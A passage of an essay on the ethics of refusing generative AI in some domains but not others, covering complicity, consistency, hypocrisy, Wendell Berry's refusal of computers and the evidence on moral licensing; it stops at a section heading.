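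Budolfson thinks some past wrongs fade in importance. He considers medical knowledge from Nazi experiments on people. In 1942 there was no other way to get it, so there were strong reasons against using it. Today researchers could easily get the same knowledge by decent means, and he thinks those reasons no longer apply. He also thinks there's little objection to a watch made in an ordinary way under the Nazi regime, but a strong one to soap made from its victims' bodies.

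By this reasoning, the objection to a chatbot trained on unlicensed work would weaken once someone could build an equally good one with permission. But a subscriber pays the company that copied the books, whereas nobody who uses the medical knowledge today is paying the Nazi regime. Many of the authors are also alive and still waiting to be paid. Even if the company could now build its chatbot without their work, that would be a poor reason not to pay them.

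### What changes from one domain to another

A subscriber's tie to the company is much the same whatever they use the chatbot for. A programmer can't restrict their monthly fee to the coding side of the business. Katz describes a similar case, in which Carla buys nothing from Big Box except an ethically made product. He compares her to an agency that gives arts funding to a government carrying out ethnic cleansing elsewhere in the country. Even if every dollar goes to struggling artists, the gift may lend the government some legitimacy, and Katz thinks the agency is complicit.

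Some requests are tied somewhat more closely than others to the people whose work was taken. If you ask an image generator for a castle in the style of Greg Rutkowski, the picture depends on his work in particular, and you have chosen to use it. If you ask for a loop that adds up a column of figures, the result probably doesn't depend on any one programmer. On Budolfson's view, taking Rutkowski's work without permission is more essential to the castle than taking any given programmer's work is to the loop. So the objection to the picture may be stronger, even though both systems were trained without permission. This difference doesn't exactly match the one between pictures and code. A landscape in no particular style may be more like the loop, and code that closely copies one person's library is more like the castle.

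Downstream wrongs vary much more, and the user is often the person who commits them.

| What someone uses AI for | What may go wrong | Who does it | Who may be complicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script to plot their own data | Usually nothing | Nobody | Nobody |
| An essay to hand in as their own work | It deceives a teacher | The student | The company, if it expects this |
| A fake photograph that a friend posts as news | It misleads readers | The friend | The person who made it, and perhaps the company |
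| A magazine cover | An illustrator loses a commission | The magazine | The company, if this is a wrong |

In the student's case, the company might be the complicit party. Katz imagines a shopkeeper, Bahani, who sells a knife to a customer who is plainly about to go on a stabbing spree. Bahani has the only knife shop in town, so his contribution is large, and he is much more complicit than Carla. A company that advertised essays no teacher could detect would be a little like Bahani. The student couldn't claim to have contributed only a little, because there would be no deception without the student.

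People who refuse AI only where it does downstream harm can therefore justify many of their refusals without a theory of complicity, but they need one if they also claim that upstream wrongs count against the uses they allow themselves.

### Customers and employees

The people who build AI are more deeply involved than those who buy it. Katz accepts that a company's employees meet Kutz's conditions, because they share an overall goal and each does part of the work. On Kutz's account, they all bear some responsibility for the wrongs that foreseeably result, and some bear more than others because of what they know and do. Many also contribute far more causally than a subscriber does, so their complicity is more serious on Lepora and Goodin's account too.

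In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's AI systems possible, asked safety-minded staff to leave the companies that build the most advanced ones. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He asks them to consider honestly whether they should take part in work that could end in disaster for everyone.

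That sounds like Kutz's argument, but Bengio also argues from effects. He thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, someone who joined a company to make AI safer may be contributing to what they fear. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI, and the Canadian and German governments have committed more than $200 million to it. He also wants researchers to join groups like LawZero, so he has an interest in persuading them to move, though he is open about it.

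Bengio doesn't condemn those who stay, and grants that they have access to information and resources that the public lacks. They can also ask who would replace them, as Bernard Williams's chemist George must before he decides about the weapons job. A careful researcher who resigns may make room for a careless one. Bengio rejects the companies' version of this argument, in which each claims to be the only one that will deploy powerful AI morally. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who accept that the race is happening and just try to make their own work as safe as possible. These colleagues are in some ways like the airman who flew to Dresden against his wishes.

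Employees can also object without leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that when Coxon resigned, some important colleagues still at Anthropic said publicly that they shared the fear of a race towards catastrophe. A subscriber who said the same thing would get much less attention.

You could therefore agree with Bengio about researchers and still think it's fine to pay $20 a month for a chatbot. A researcher gives an AI company years of skilled work towards a goal they share, and knows more than outsiders about the risks, whereas a subscriber provides a few billionths of its revenue to get something else done. Some customers fall in between, such as an executive who commits a large firm to a multi-year contract. The executive may not care whether the AI company succeeds, but contributes far more than a subscriber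 and can ask before signing how it treats its data workers.

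## What does consistency require across domains?

People who refuse AI pictures but use AI code often hear that they are inconsistent. Some are, depending on the reasons they give. A reason that applies in the same way to both can't count heavily against pictures and not at all against code.

Consistency requires giving a reason against using AI the same weight in every domain where it applies to the same degree. Different verdicts about two domains are therefore consistent only if the domains differ in a relevant way. The reason may be weaker in one of them, other reasons may apply, or refusing may mean giving up more.

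In the simple model from earlier, using AI is wrong when the upstream reason *u* plus the particular harm *d* is greater than *b*, the burden of refusing. Suppose an illustrator sets *u* at 4 points in every domain (all these numbers are invented). For pictures, *d* is 3 because of the harm to other illustrators, and *b* is 1. For code, *d* is 0 and *b* is 6.

- Pictures: 4 + 3 is greater than 1, so refuse.
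- Code: 4 + 0 is less than 6, so accept.

Both verdicts use the same 4, and consistency requires the illustrator to count it for code as well as for pictures. If a friend offered to do the coding for free, so that the burden of refusing was only 2, the illustrator would have to refuse AI code too.

Consistency is a modest standard, met even by someone who uses AI for everything and has never worried about it. If your judgments don't fit together, you have to change one of them, but it can be any of them. If you object to AI image generation on grounds that also apply to your coding assistant, you could give up the assistant, start generating pictures, or decide that the objection never mattered much.

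| Objection | Does it vary by domain? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Companies trained models on people's work without permission | Usually not much | What went into the model, and on what terms |
| Data workers get low pay and see disturbing material | No | The company and its suppliers |
| Data centres use electricity and water | Only indirectly | How much computing the task takes, and where |
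| AI companies are gaining too much power | Hardly | How much money and usage the user provides |
| A company makes bad donations or military deals | No | Which company it is |
| AI takes paid work from people | Yes | Whether the user would otherwise have paid someone |
| AI deceives an audience | Yes | What the audience expects and what the user discloses |
| The user loses a skill | Yes | Whether the user needs that skill |
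| Mistakes hurt somebody | Yes | Who relies on the result and who checks it |
| Using AI encourages others | Somewhat | Who finds out |

An objection that applies equally to AI pictures and AI code can't by itself explain why someone refuses the pictures and accepts the code. It can still be part of the explanation, as the 4 points were, because the same reason may be decisive in one domain but not in another.

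### Three people and their reasons

An illustrator refuses to use image generators but uses a coding assistant to build a website for selling prints. The illustrator says that AI companies took artists' work without asking, that other illustrators lose commissions to generated pictures, and that data centres use too much power.

The illustrator can't justify using a coding assistant while refusing image generators by appealing to consent, since the assistant's makers probably took programmers' code and novelists' books in much the same way. The illustrator could object only to the taking of artists' work, but would then have to defend caring more about a wrong to colleagues than about the same wrong to novelists. Electricity use doesn't justify the difference either, because a long session with a coding assistant can use far more than generating a few pictures.

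An illustrator's objection that image generators take commissions can explain why the illustrator refuses them but uses an AI assistant to build a website, provided that the illustrator would otherwise have built the site alone or gone without one. If the assistant replaced a web designer who would have charged $800, the illustrator has taken work from the designer just as a magazine takes work from illustrators when it generates its covers.

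The illustrator also didn't mention that refusing generated pictures is easy for someone who can already draw, while learning to build a website might take weeks. This difference may well justify using AI only for the website, but it limits what the illustrator can say to other people. Someone who can program but can't draw could use the same argument to generate pictures and refuse generated code.

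Suppose a programmer uses AI to generate pictures for a blog but refuses to use AI coding assistants. The programmer doesn't want to forget how to code, worries about hidden mistakes, and objects that AI companies ignore share-alike licences. The concern about skill is consistent with using AI for pictures, because the programmer makes a living by understanding code and never meant to learn to draw. So is the concern about mistakes, because an extra finger on a cartoon hand can't leave people short of rent the way a bug in payroll software can.

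The licences don't justify refusing AI for code while accepting it for pictures. Programmers who chose those licences allowed at least some copying, whereas most illustrators allowed none, so the complaint counts at least as much against the pictures. The programmer can keep the distinction but should stop giving licences as a reason for it.

A doctor uses AI to write up notes after appointments but won't use it to write a poem for a colleague's retirement party. Most people would find this sensible, even though the notes are the riskier use. A wrong dose in a patient's notes is much worse than a bad rhyme, and the notes contain private information. If the doctor's objection is that AI is too unreliable to write poems, that objection applies even more strongly to notes that nobody checks.

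The benefit to patients might justify the doctor's use of AI for notes. If the notes used to take an hour a day, and the doctor now checks the generated ones carefully in 20 minutes and spends the other 40 with patients, the patients gain a lot. If the clinic simply books more appointments and the doctor stops checking, the justification is much weaker. The colleague would rather have a poem the doctor wrote, and that is reason enough not to use AI for it. The doctor may think the treatment of data workers counts against both uses and that only the notes do enough good to outweigh it.

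### Not in my trade

The illustrator and the programmer each protect their own trade but use AI to do without the other's. Make Tech Easier, a technology site, calls this "AI NIMBYism", after people who support new buildings as long as they go up somewhere else. The article's writer admits to having been one of those who objected to AI articles but happily illustrated their own with AI pictures. Other examples are designers who ask ChatGPT for captions and musicians who generate their album art. The article offers anecdotes and no survey, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

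The writer resolves the inconsistency by no longer objecting to AI writing, reasoning that anyone who accepts AI in their own field can fairly use it in other people's. This doesn't answer the illustrators' objection, because accepting AI in your own field doesn't give you permission to use it in theirs.

A complaint can also be true when the person making it stands to gain. Tenants with damp walls benefit from having them fixed, but their complaints are still true. People may speak up about their own trade simply because they know it best. An illustrator sees which magazines have stopped calling but may not know what has happened to caption writers. That is a decent excuse for not mentioning them, but only until a caption writer explains their situation.

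A better test is to imagine the trades reversed. A designer who wouldn't accept "it's only mathematics" as an excuse from a programmer who generates logos with AI shouldn't use it to excuse generating code. Anyone who fails this test has a bias to correct, though they might correct it by taking other people's complaints more seriously.

That is roughly how someone who refuses AI out of solidarity would reply. Some of the queer artists who refused generative AI did so partly for the sake of other artists, and the games jurors who objected to AI code were standing up for programmers. But solidarity doesn't require refusing AI everywhere. When train drivers go on strike, other unions usually let the drivers decide what to ask for. If most illustrators want people to avoid image generators and most programmers welcome coding assistants, respecting both groups means refusing AI images and accepting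 AI code. Wen found something like this split in the games industry.

This is probably the best defence of the illustrator's line, but it depends on knowing who speaks for a trade. Most programmers who like coding assistants have jobs. Graduates who can't find a first programming job may see the tools differently, but their views won't be heard in the workplace.

### Inconsistency without hypocrisy

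Critics often accuse people who refuse AI only for some uses of hypocrisy, which is a different charge from inconsistency. People are inconsistent when their judgments don't fit together, whereas hypocrisy concerns how their conduct compares with what they profess or demand of others.

Inconsistency and hypocrisy can occur separately. Suppose you refuse AI pictures because of how companies treat data workers, but use AI code without thinking about it, and never mention either to anyone. Your judgments are inconsistent, but you aren't a hypocrite, because you haven't pretended anything. A columnist who condemns all generative AI but secretly has a chatbot write the column is a hypocrite, even though the columnist's judgments may be perfectly consistent.

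The philosophers Isserow and Klein point out that a mismatch between words and actions isn't enough to make someone a hypocrite, since people change their minds and are sometimes too weak to do what they think is right. Heiss's self-confessed hypocrisy about coding tools looks more like weakness of will, or doubt about whether the tools' usefulness justifies keeping them.

Even a real hypocrite may have a sound argument. If a columnist who uses a chatbot argues that training on pirated books wrongs novelists, the argument depends on what happened to the novelists, not on the columnist's own habits. First Things' *What's So Bad About Hypocrisy?* makes much the same point about moral codes in general, since people with strong convictions will inevitably sometimes fall short of them.

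Hypocrisy can still be evidence. If nearly everyone who said that people should give up coding assistants kept using one, we could reasonably suspect that giving them up is a greater sacrifice than they claim, or that they don't believe what they say. In the model, this would be a reason to raise our estimate of *b*, but not to change our estimate of *u*.

### Who may blame whom

Suppose an art director uses ChatGPT to write every press release but shouts at a junior designer for generating an icon with AI. Even if the designer did something wrong, they may feel entitled to answer, "Who are you to tell me?" Philosophers say the director lacks standing to blame the designer, much as a stranger lacks standing to tell you off for being late to your sister's wedding.

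In an influential 2010 explanation, R. Jay Wallace argued that people have an interest in not being condemned by others, and that morality protects this interest as long as they behave well. The art director has also behaved badly, but condemns the designer while expecting to be left in peace. This treats the designer's interest as less important than the director's, although the two are moral equals. It is a separate wrong from anything the director did with ChatGPT. Fritz and Miller (2021) defend a version of this account and compare it with a rival account, which holds that hypocrites lose their standing because they don't take the rule they are enforcing seriously.

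Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, raises a problem for Wallace's explanation. Accurate blame from a hypocrite often seems better than silence, since the designer may learn something from it. But if such blame treats the designer as an inferior, it may not be better.

Upadhyaya thinks people guilty of similar wrongs should be willing to think them through together. They know from experience how people slide into the behaviour and what helps to stop it, and none of them can claim moral superiority. The hypocrite makes this impossible by refusing to discuss one of the two wrongs. A director who admits the wrong but won't discuss it, saying "Yes, fine, I use ChatGPT, but we're talking about you", is still a hypocrite.

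The two wrongs need only be similar, and they count as similar if they call for similar responses, such as the same sort of apology or change of habits. In one of Upadhyaya's examples, a person who takes unnecessary flights blames other people for eating meat, when both harm the climate. Whether a user of AI code can blame a user of AI pictures therefore depends on what the blame is for. A programmer who blames someone for supporting a company that mistreats data workers has done something similar and ought to admit it. But a programmer who deceives nobody has done nothing similar to passing off a generated picture as a painting.

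### What people dislike about hypocrites

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), psychologists Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand reported five online experiments testing why people mind hypocrisy so much. They suspected that when you condemn something, other people assume you don't do it, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation by deception.

*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a first experiment in which 619 participants read four stories, about an athlete taking drugs, a student cheating in chemistry, an employee missing a deadline and a member of a hiking club being unfaithful. In some versions, the character they would later judge condemned the behaviour, and in others somebody else did. Condemning it improved participants' opinion of the character, but only if they didn't know how the character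 actually behaved. In the second experiment, condemning the behaviour did more for a character's reputation than saying "I don't do that".

The third experiment compared hypocrites with liars. Its 451 participants read about characters who privately did something mildly wrong, such as downloading music illegally or dodging jury duty. Each character had earlier condemned the behaviour, denied doing it, or said nothing about it. Participants used sliding scales to rate qualities such as how trustworthy, likeable and good the character was. A replication used the same stories with 338 people.

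| What the character had said | Average rating, original | Average rating, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned the behaviour | 32.1 | 34.6 |
| Denied doing it | 36.2 | 36.1 |
| Nothing | 44.8 | 46.7 |

In both the original study and the replication, hypocrites were rated much less favorably than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The evidence that people dislike hypocrites even more than liars is weaker. That gap was about four points in the original and one and a half in the replication, which had too few participants to reliably detect a difference as large as the original one.

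The fourth experiment matters most for selective refusers. It added "honest hypocrites", who condemned the behaviour and admitted that they sometimes did it too. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who did it and said nothing. In the fifth, admitting to an equally serious but unrelated wrong didn't help the characters. So confession seems to help only when it corrects the false impression that the condemnation gave.

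If this carries over to AI, what a selective refuser should disclose depends on what they have said. An illustrator who announces "I refuse AI because it's built on theft" leads people to assume that they don't use a coding assistant, so they should mention it if they do. If they say "I don't use image generators because they take work from illustrators", nobody will infer anything about code. But the experiments only covered people who did the same thing they condemned, and the participants were judging strangers in very short stories. The participants may also be too forgiving. Someone who condemns downloading music but admits to doing it is still downloading it, and Upadhyaya would ask for more than an admission.

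### Whether half a refusal is worse than none

Some critics say that if you won't give up AI altogether, you might as well use it for everything. This claim resembles a serious philosophical puzzle. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, discusses Joe Horton's 2017 version. Two children are about to die, and you can do nothing, save one of them by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice.

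1. It is permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is such a large sacrifice.
2. It is wrong to save only one, because saving both would cost you no more.
3. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to take the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
4. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

The conclusion is hard to believe, because it implies that someone who dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other should let both die.

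In a similar case with AI, a single sacrifice would have to make two refusals possible. Say you use two image generators whose makers copied different groups of artists. To do without generators, you would have to spend 200 hours learning to draw, and perhaps you may decline to do that. But if you put in the 200 hours, give up one generator and keep the other only because you dislike the artists it copied, you seem to act wrongly. By the same steps, you ought to have kept both.

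Horton rejects the first premise for people who are willing to make the sacrifice. If you are prepared to lose your arms to save one child, you can't use your arms as an excuse for not saving the other. You ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to save one. Pummer sees two difficulties with this view. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice goes beyond the call of duty, because their willingness turns the sacrifice into a duty. It also implies that if two people both do nothing, the one who was willing to help has done wrong, while the one who never cared has not.

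Pummer rejects the third premise instead. In his example, you can press one button to save a hundred children, or another to save the same hundred and another child's foot. Either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. It may be wrong not to save the foot, but it would be absurd to say that you ought to let the hundred children die if you aren't going to save the foot. Pummer thinks that saving only the hundred is conditionally permissible, meaning permissible if you won't do the best thing. In that case, you may also do nothing.

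Under either solution, giving up one generator is acceptable if you aren't going to give up both, so neither supports the critic who says you might as well use everything. The third premise does hold in some cases. If you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing rather than something nasty, because a nasty remark is worse than silence. A partial refusal would be similar if it did some harm of its own, for example if a studio advertised itself as free of AI while using AI to generate all its backgrounds.

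Upadhyaya thinks hypocritical blame has the same structure as the puzzle, and illustrates this with an example from Shelly Kagan. You risk your life by entering a burning building, find a baby and a caged parrot, and carry out only the parrot because taking both would be awkward. Saving the parrot is better than saving neither, but it is still wrong because you could have saved the baby as well. Likewise, the art director's outburst might do the designer more good than silence, but the director could easily have discussed both of their habits.

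In most selective refusal, each further refusal requires an extra sacrifice, which is an excuse that the person who saves only one child lacks. Heiss gives up nothing by avoiding pictures that Heiss finds repulsive, but would lose time every week by giving up help with code.

### Freedom to choose where to refuse

Another defence of selective refusal is that it doesn't always require a difference between the two domains. If you give $100 to one good charity and nothing to another that is equally good, nobody calls you inconsistent. Kant's imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, leave people this sort of freedom.

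Travis Rieder's *Catastrophe Ethics* applies a similar idea to climate change and other enormous problems that we all contribute to a little. In an adapted extract, *How to Make Tough Choices in a Morally Exhausting World*, Rieder (2024) describes an environmentalist friend who posted a picture from a beach. One of the first people to reply asked how much carbon she had emitted to get there. Rieder sympathises. He switched from cow's milk to almond milk to reduce emissions, then learned that a single almond takes more than three gallons of water to grow.

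Rieder thinks people in this position feel torn between purity, which would require withdrawing from everything harmful, and nihilism, the view that nothing they do matters. Purity is impossible because everyone consumes something. But that doesn't mean nothing matters, because an act can be good without being a duty. In Next Big Idea Club's *Ethics in the Age of Catastrophe*, he describes seeing a turtle crawl across a busy road near his home. He doesn't think anyone has a duty to rescue wild animals, but he still had a reason to help that one.

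Rieder distinguishes negative reasons not to be part of a problem from positive reasons to help solve it. In the Hastings Center's *Catastrophe Ethics and Charitable Giving*, he argues that there is far more to do than any one person could manage, so each of us may choose how to help according to our values, talents and circumstances. He drives and travels a good deal, and he thinks that continuing to benefit from emissions gives him an especially strong reason to give. He decided to donate part of the proceeds from his book to Cool Earth, a charity that protects rainforest by supporting the people who live there.

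On this view, a programmer could think the reasons against AI pictures and AI code are equally strong, but refuse only the pictures and also give money to a data workers' group. This is consistent because the programmer doesn't deny that the reasons apply to code. But the programmer can't then tell other people that they are wrong to generate pictures, since they are also free to choose where to refuse and may refuse code instead.

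One reader of the Hastings Center essay complained that reasoning like this is why Americans do too little about the climate. Such reasoning is easy to abuse. Aylsworth and Castro's "if not now, when" test helps, because someone who never finds a suitable occasion to refuse anything isn't exercising a freedom to choose when to act. Someone who refuses only what they never wanted hasn't done much either.

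Two other limits on this freedom are more serious. First, Rieder accepts that one person's contribution makes no meaningful difference, and infers that nobody has a duty to withhold it. If Isaacs and colleagues are right that one purchase has a real effect on average, that inference fails, and the freedom has to rest on how much anyone can be asked to do. Second, people have much less freedom over what they owe to particular individuals. They can't choose which creditors to pay in the way they choose which charities to support. If using a chatbot wrongs the novelists whose books trained it, donating to protect the rainforest doesn't make it up to them. Rieder himself says that he can boycott companies that use slave labour, so he doesn't treat every harm as one we may choose to live with.

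### Wendell Berry's pencil

People had this argument about computers long before chatbots. In 1987 the Kentucky farmer and writer Wendell Berry published *Why I Am Not Going to Buy a Computer*. He did almost all his farm work with horses and wrote by daylight with a pencil or pen, and his wife typed up his work on a 1956 Royal typewriter. He didn't want to use electricity from strip-mined coal to write against the destruction of nature. He also doubted that a computer would improve his writing, and said he would speak of computers more respectfully once somebody had used one to write something demonstrably better than Dante.

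Berry listed nine standards for a new tool, including that it should be cheaper than the old one, do clearly better work, use less energy and be repairable near home. The last was that it shouldn't replace or disrupt anything good that already exists, including relationships. A computer would have replaced his wife's part in the work, and she was his best critic. The standards apply to tools in general, so Berry could judge a computer and a plough on the same grounds, much as the consistency principle requires.

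*Harper's* reprinted the essay and received 20 letters about it, three of them favourable. It published five, all hostile. Nathaniel Borenstein observed that a quill pen best met the standards. Bradley Johnson thought it ironic that a writer so aware of how things are connected would appear in a magazine that advertised Marlboro and Phillips Petroleum.

Berry replied to Johnson that he had already admitted his dependence on the energy companies in the first paragraph of his essay. He had never proposed to give up all harmful technology at once, because he didn't know how. He wanted to limit his use of it, which he did know how to do to some extent. This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, though Johnson would have had a case if Berry had said that any connection with an oil company was intolerable.

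Another correspondent asked where to draw the line. In a later essay, *Feminism, the Body, and the Machine*, Berry calls this an intelligent question "worth losing some sleep over". He knew how to draw the line only where it was easy, and happily did without a television, a motorboat and a second home. But he still drove, because country people without public transport can't easily be useful to one another otherwise. He also still flew and cut his wood with a chainsaw, though the only advantage he could name for either was speed. He thought we should draw the line wherever it is easy, and that eventually we would have to draw it even where it isn't.

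In the model's terms, Berry refuses wherever *b* is small. That is consistent, but it doesn't account for how much harm each refusal prevents. A car uses far more energy than a desktop computer, so the easy refusals may be the least important ones. Berry knew this, and called himself "in bondage" to the car industry.

Refusing was also easy for Berry partly because his wife did the typing. Several letters accused him of exploiting her, and one described "Wife" as a low-tech device that saves energy. Berry replied that the writers knew nothing about his marriage, and that she might do the work because she liked it. That is a fair reply, but if a refusal is easy for one person because another does the work, the other person's time should count too. An academic who refuses to let AI transcribe interviews, and gives the recordings to a research assistant instead, ought to ask what the assistant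 thinks.

Berry still had no computer three decades later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Wendell Berry is still not going to buy a computer*. A recent essay, *Why I Will Not*, recommends his reasoning to people who are deciding about AI. His ninth standard is easy to apply to AI. If you start sending your drafts to a chatbot instead of the friend who usually reads them, you may get quicker comments but see less of the friend.

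How easy something is to refuse also changes with time. Berry noticed that people had learned within a few years to "need" things they used to live without. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* makes a similar point about long-haul flights, which people were hooked on before they understood what jets do to the climate. A programmer who learned the trade before 2022 can still give up a coding assistant and be slow for a month or two. A programmer who has never worked without one would find it much harder, and by Berry's rule would have a better excuse for keeping it.

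## Does refusing AI in one place loosen conduct in others?

Berry drew the line wherever refusing was easy, but people may excuse worse conduct in themselves after an easy refusal. An illustrator who gives up image generators may feel so good about it that they send clients a chatbot's answers without checking them, or leave a coding assistant running all night on a whim. Psychologists call this moral licensing, the supposed tendency to behave worse after behaving well. If it is common and strong, refusing AI in one domain could do less good than it appears to, or even backfire.

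This argument often mixes a prediction with a complaint. The prediction is that the illustrator will use AI more carelessly than if they had never given up image generators. If they were always going to use a coding assistant, their use of it isn't an example of licensing. The complaint is that the illustrator has gained a clear conscience too easily, by giving up something they hardly wanted. Experiments can test the prediction, but the complaint could be fair even if the illustrator's conduct never changed.

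*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that licensing might work. With moral credits, the illustrator knows that sending unchecked answers is wrong but feels that earlier good acts make up for it. With moral credentials, earlier good acts change how the later act looks. For example, if a studio with a "No Gen AI" seal releases a picture of a hand with six fingers, players may assume that an artist made a mistake.

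### The first experiments

In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) approached 202 Princeton students and asked some of them whether five statements about women were right or wrong. One group read blatant versions, such as "Most women are not really smart", and rejected about four of the five on average. Another group read the same statements about "some women" and rejected about half. A third group read no statements. All the students then imagined running a small cement company and said whether a job negotiating with builders suited one sex better.

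On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured men, the men who had rejected the blatant statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for the men in the "some women" group and 4.6 for those who had read no statements. Women averaged about 4.4 whatever they had read, perhaps because the blatant statements insulted them. Monin and Miller also had 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were without accepting or rejecting them. This had no such effect, so merely reading sexist remarks doesn't seem to explain the result.

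Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong tested generosity and honesty in *Do Green Products Make Us Better People?* (2010). According to Begley's *Environmental hypocrisy*, they sent 156 Toronto students to online shops that sold either mostly green or mostly conventional products. Some students only browsed, and others could spend up to $25. Each student then had $6 to divide with a partner.

| What the students did | Offered after the green shop | Offered after the conventional shop |
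|---|---|---|
| Only browsed | $2.12 | $1.59 |
| Bought something | $1.76 | $2.18 |

So people were more generous after seeing green products but less generous after buying them. In another experiment, green buyers were more likely to misreport what they saw on a screen to earn more. They also took more than they were owed when they paid themselves from an envelope of cash, though Scienceline's *Going green can make you mean* (2010) puts the theft at only 56 Canadian cents.

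These students are poor stand-ins for people who refuse AI on principle. Mazar and Zhong assigned each student to a shop, so the green buyers hadn't chosen to shop green and had given nothing up.

### What larger studies found

Psychologists compare experiments by effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Here a positive number means that people who had done something good then behaved worse than a comparison group, and zero means no difference. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

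The effect among Monin and Miller's men was 0.87 standard deviations. If you picked one man at random from each of the two groups that read statements, the one who had rejected the blatant versions would favour men more strongly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This assumes the scores follow a bell curve. When a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with 3,134 people, they found an effect of only 0.15, which corresponds to 54%.

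*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) cites that result and examines two earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. The first, published in 2015, covered 91 studies and estimated the effect at 0.31, and the second, from 2017, estimated it at 0.32. But psychologists are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so an average of the available results can be too high.

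Kuper and Bott corrected for publication bias in two ways. If small experiments get published only when they find large effects, smaller published experiments will tend to show larger effects. The first method uses this trend to estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would find, and gave −0.05, a tiny effect in the opposite direction. The second method estimates how often disappointing results go unpublished and adjusts for the missing ones, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspect that the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

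They also found that the 2017 meta-analysis had recorded one effect from Mazar and Zhong's work as 3.2, about six times the correct figure of 0.53. The error arose because Mazar and Zhong had labelled one measure of spread as another.

Attempts to reproduce the experiments' results have mostly failed. *Green consumption does not make people cheat* (Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová, 2019) reports three experiments with 1,274 people, one closely modelled on Mazar and Zhong's, that found no effect of green shopping on cheating. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) covers a case closer to selective AI use, in which both acts belong to the same domain. Its 1,765 participants were no less willing to support green energy policy after recalling green things they had done.

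Xiao and colleagues repeated another of Monin and Miller's experiments with 932 Americans. Participants first chose one of five job applicants. The best applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. Participants then said whether a different job was better suited to one sex or race. Choosing the Black applicant had almost no effect on the second answer. Participants who had the chance to choose the woman favoured men less afterwards, by about 0.4, which is the opposite of licensing.

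In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues tried to replicate 25 findings. They chose at random from published studies that they could run online, which avoided the suspicion that they had picked weak experiments, and used two and a half times as many participants as the originals.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| The opposite of licensing | 4% | 20% |
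| Neither | 24% | 72% |

### Whether anybody is watching

The best current evidence suggests that being observed may help explain why some experiments find moral licensing and others don't. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted the experiments by whether anyone could see what participants did. Participants in some experiments were alone or online, while those in others knew that somebody would see their responses, for example because they answered the experimenter directly.

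After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when somebody was watching and −0.01 when nobody was. The table shows these and the earlier figures as the chance that someone who has just done something good behaves worse than a person from the comparison group.

| Estimate | Effect size | Chance of behaving worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 meta-analysis, uncorrected | 0.31 | 59% |
| Kuper and Bott, first correction | −0.05 | 49% |
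| Kuper and Bott, second correction | 0.18 | 55% |
| Rotella and colleagues, somebody watching | 0.51 | 64% |
| Rotella and colleagues, nobody watching | −0.01 | 50% |

Rotella and colleagues think the explanation is reputation. Once people have seen you behave well, you can relax a little without losing their good opinion, but a good deed that nobody saw doesn't give you that freedom. This would also explain many of the failed replications, since psychologists have moved much of their work online. Before correction, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* gives an average effect of 0.30 for in-person experiments and 0.07 for online ones.

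The 0.51 figure is uncertain. It comes from only 11 results with 546 participants, and its plausible range is 0.00 to 0.79. The experiments with an observer may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Xiao and colleagues doubt that the lack of an observer explains their results, because it doesn't account for why the effect was absent in one scenario and reversed in the other.

### When one good act leads to another

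Evidence also suggests that people try to stay consistent with their own good behaviour. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, combined 217 results from 31,242 people. The strongest evidence for consistency came from the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request and then a larger one. In one study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Across studies that asked for help of this kind, the effect was −0.44, so a person who had faced the small request first behaved better than someone who hadn't about 62% of the time.

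Ferguson and colleagues found reliable licensing only when the second act was bad, such as cheating, with an effect of 0.25. An earlier good deed didn't reliably lead people to give less to charity or decline to volunteer. They conclude that no current theory readily explains the whole pattern. In one task, people write about themselves using words for good qualities, such as "fair" and "generous". One team found that this made people give less to charity, and another that it made them more helpful. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes experiments with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which confirmed the drop in giving.

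Both patterns could apply to AI. Passing off unchecked work is a bad act, so it is more like the acts in the experiments where licensing appeared. But cancelling ChatGPT, as Bregman asks people to do, looks more like agreeing to the small request in the foot-in-the-door studies, and someone who does it may be more willing to do something harder.

### The nearest study of AI

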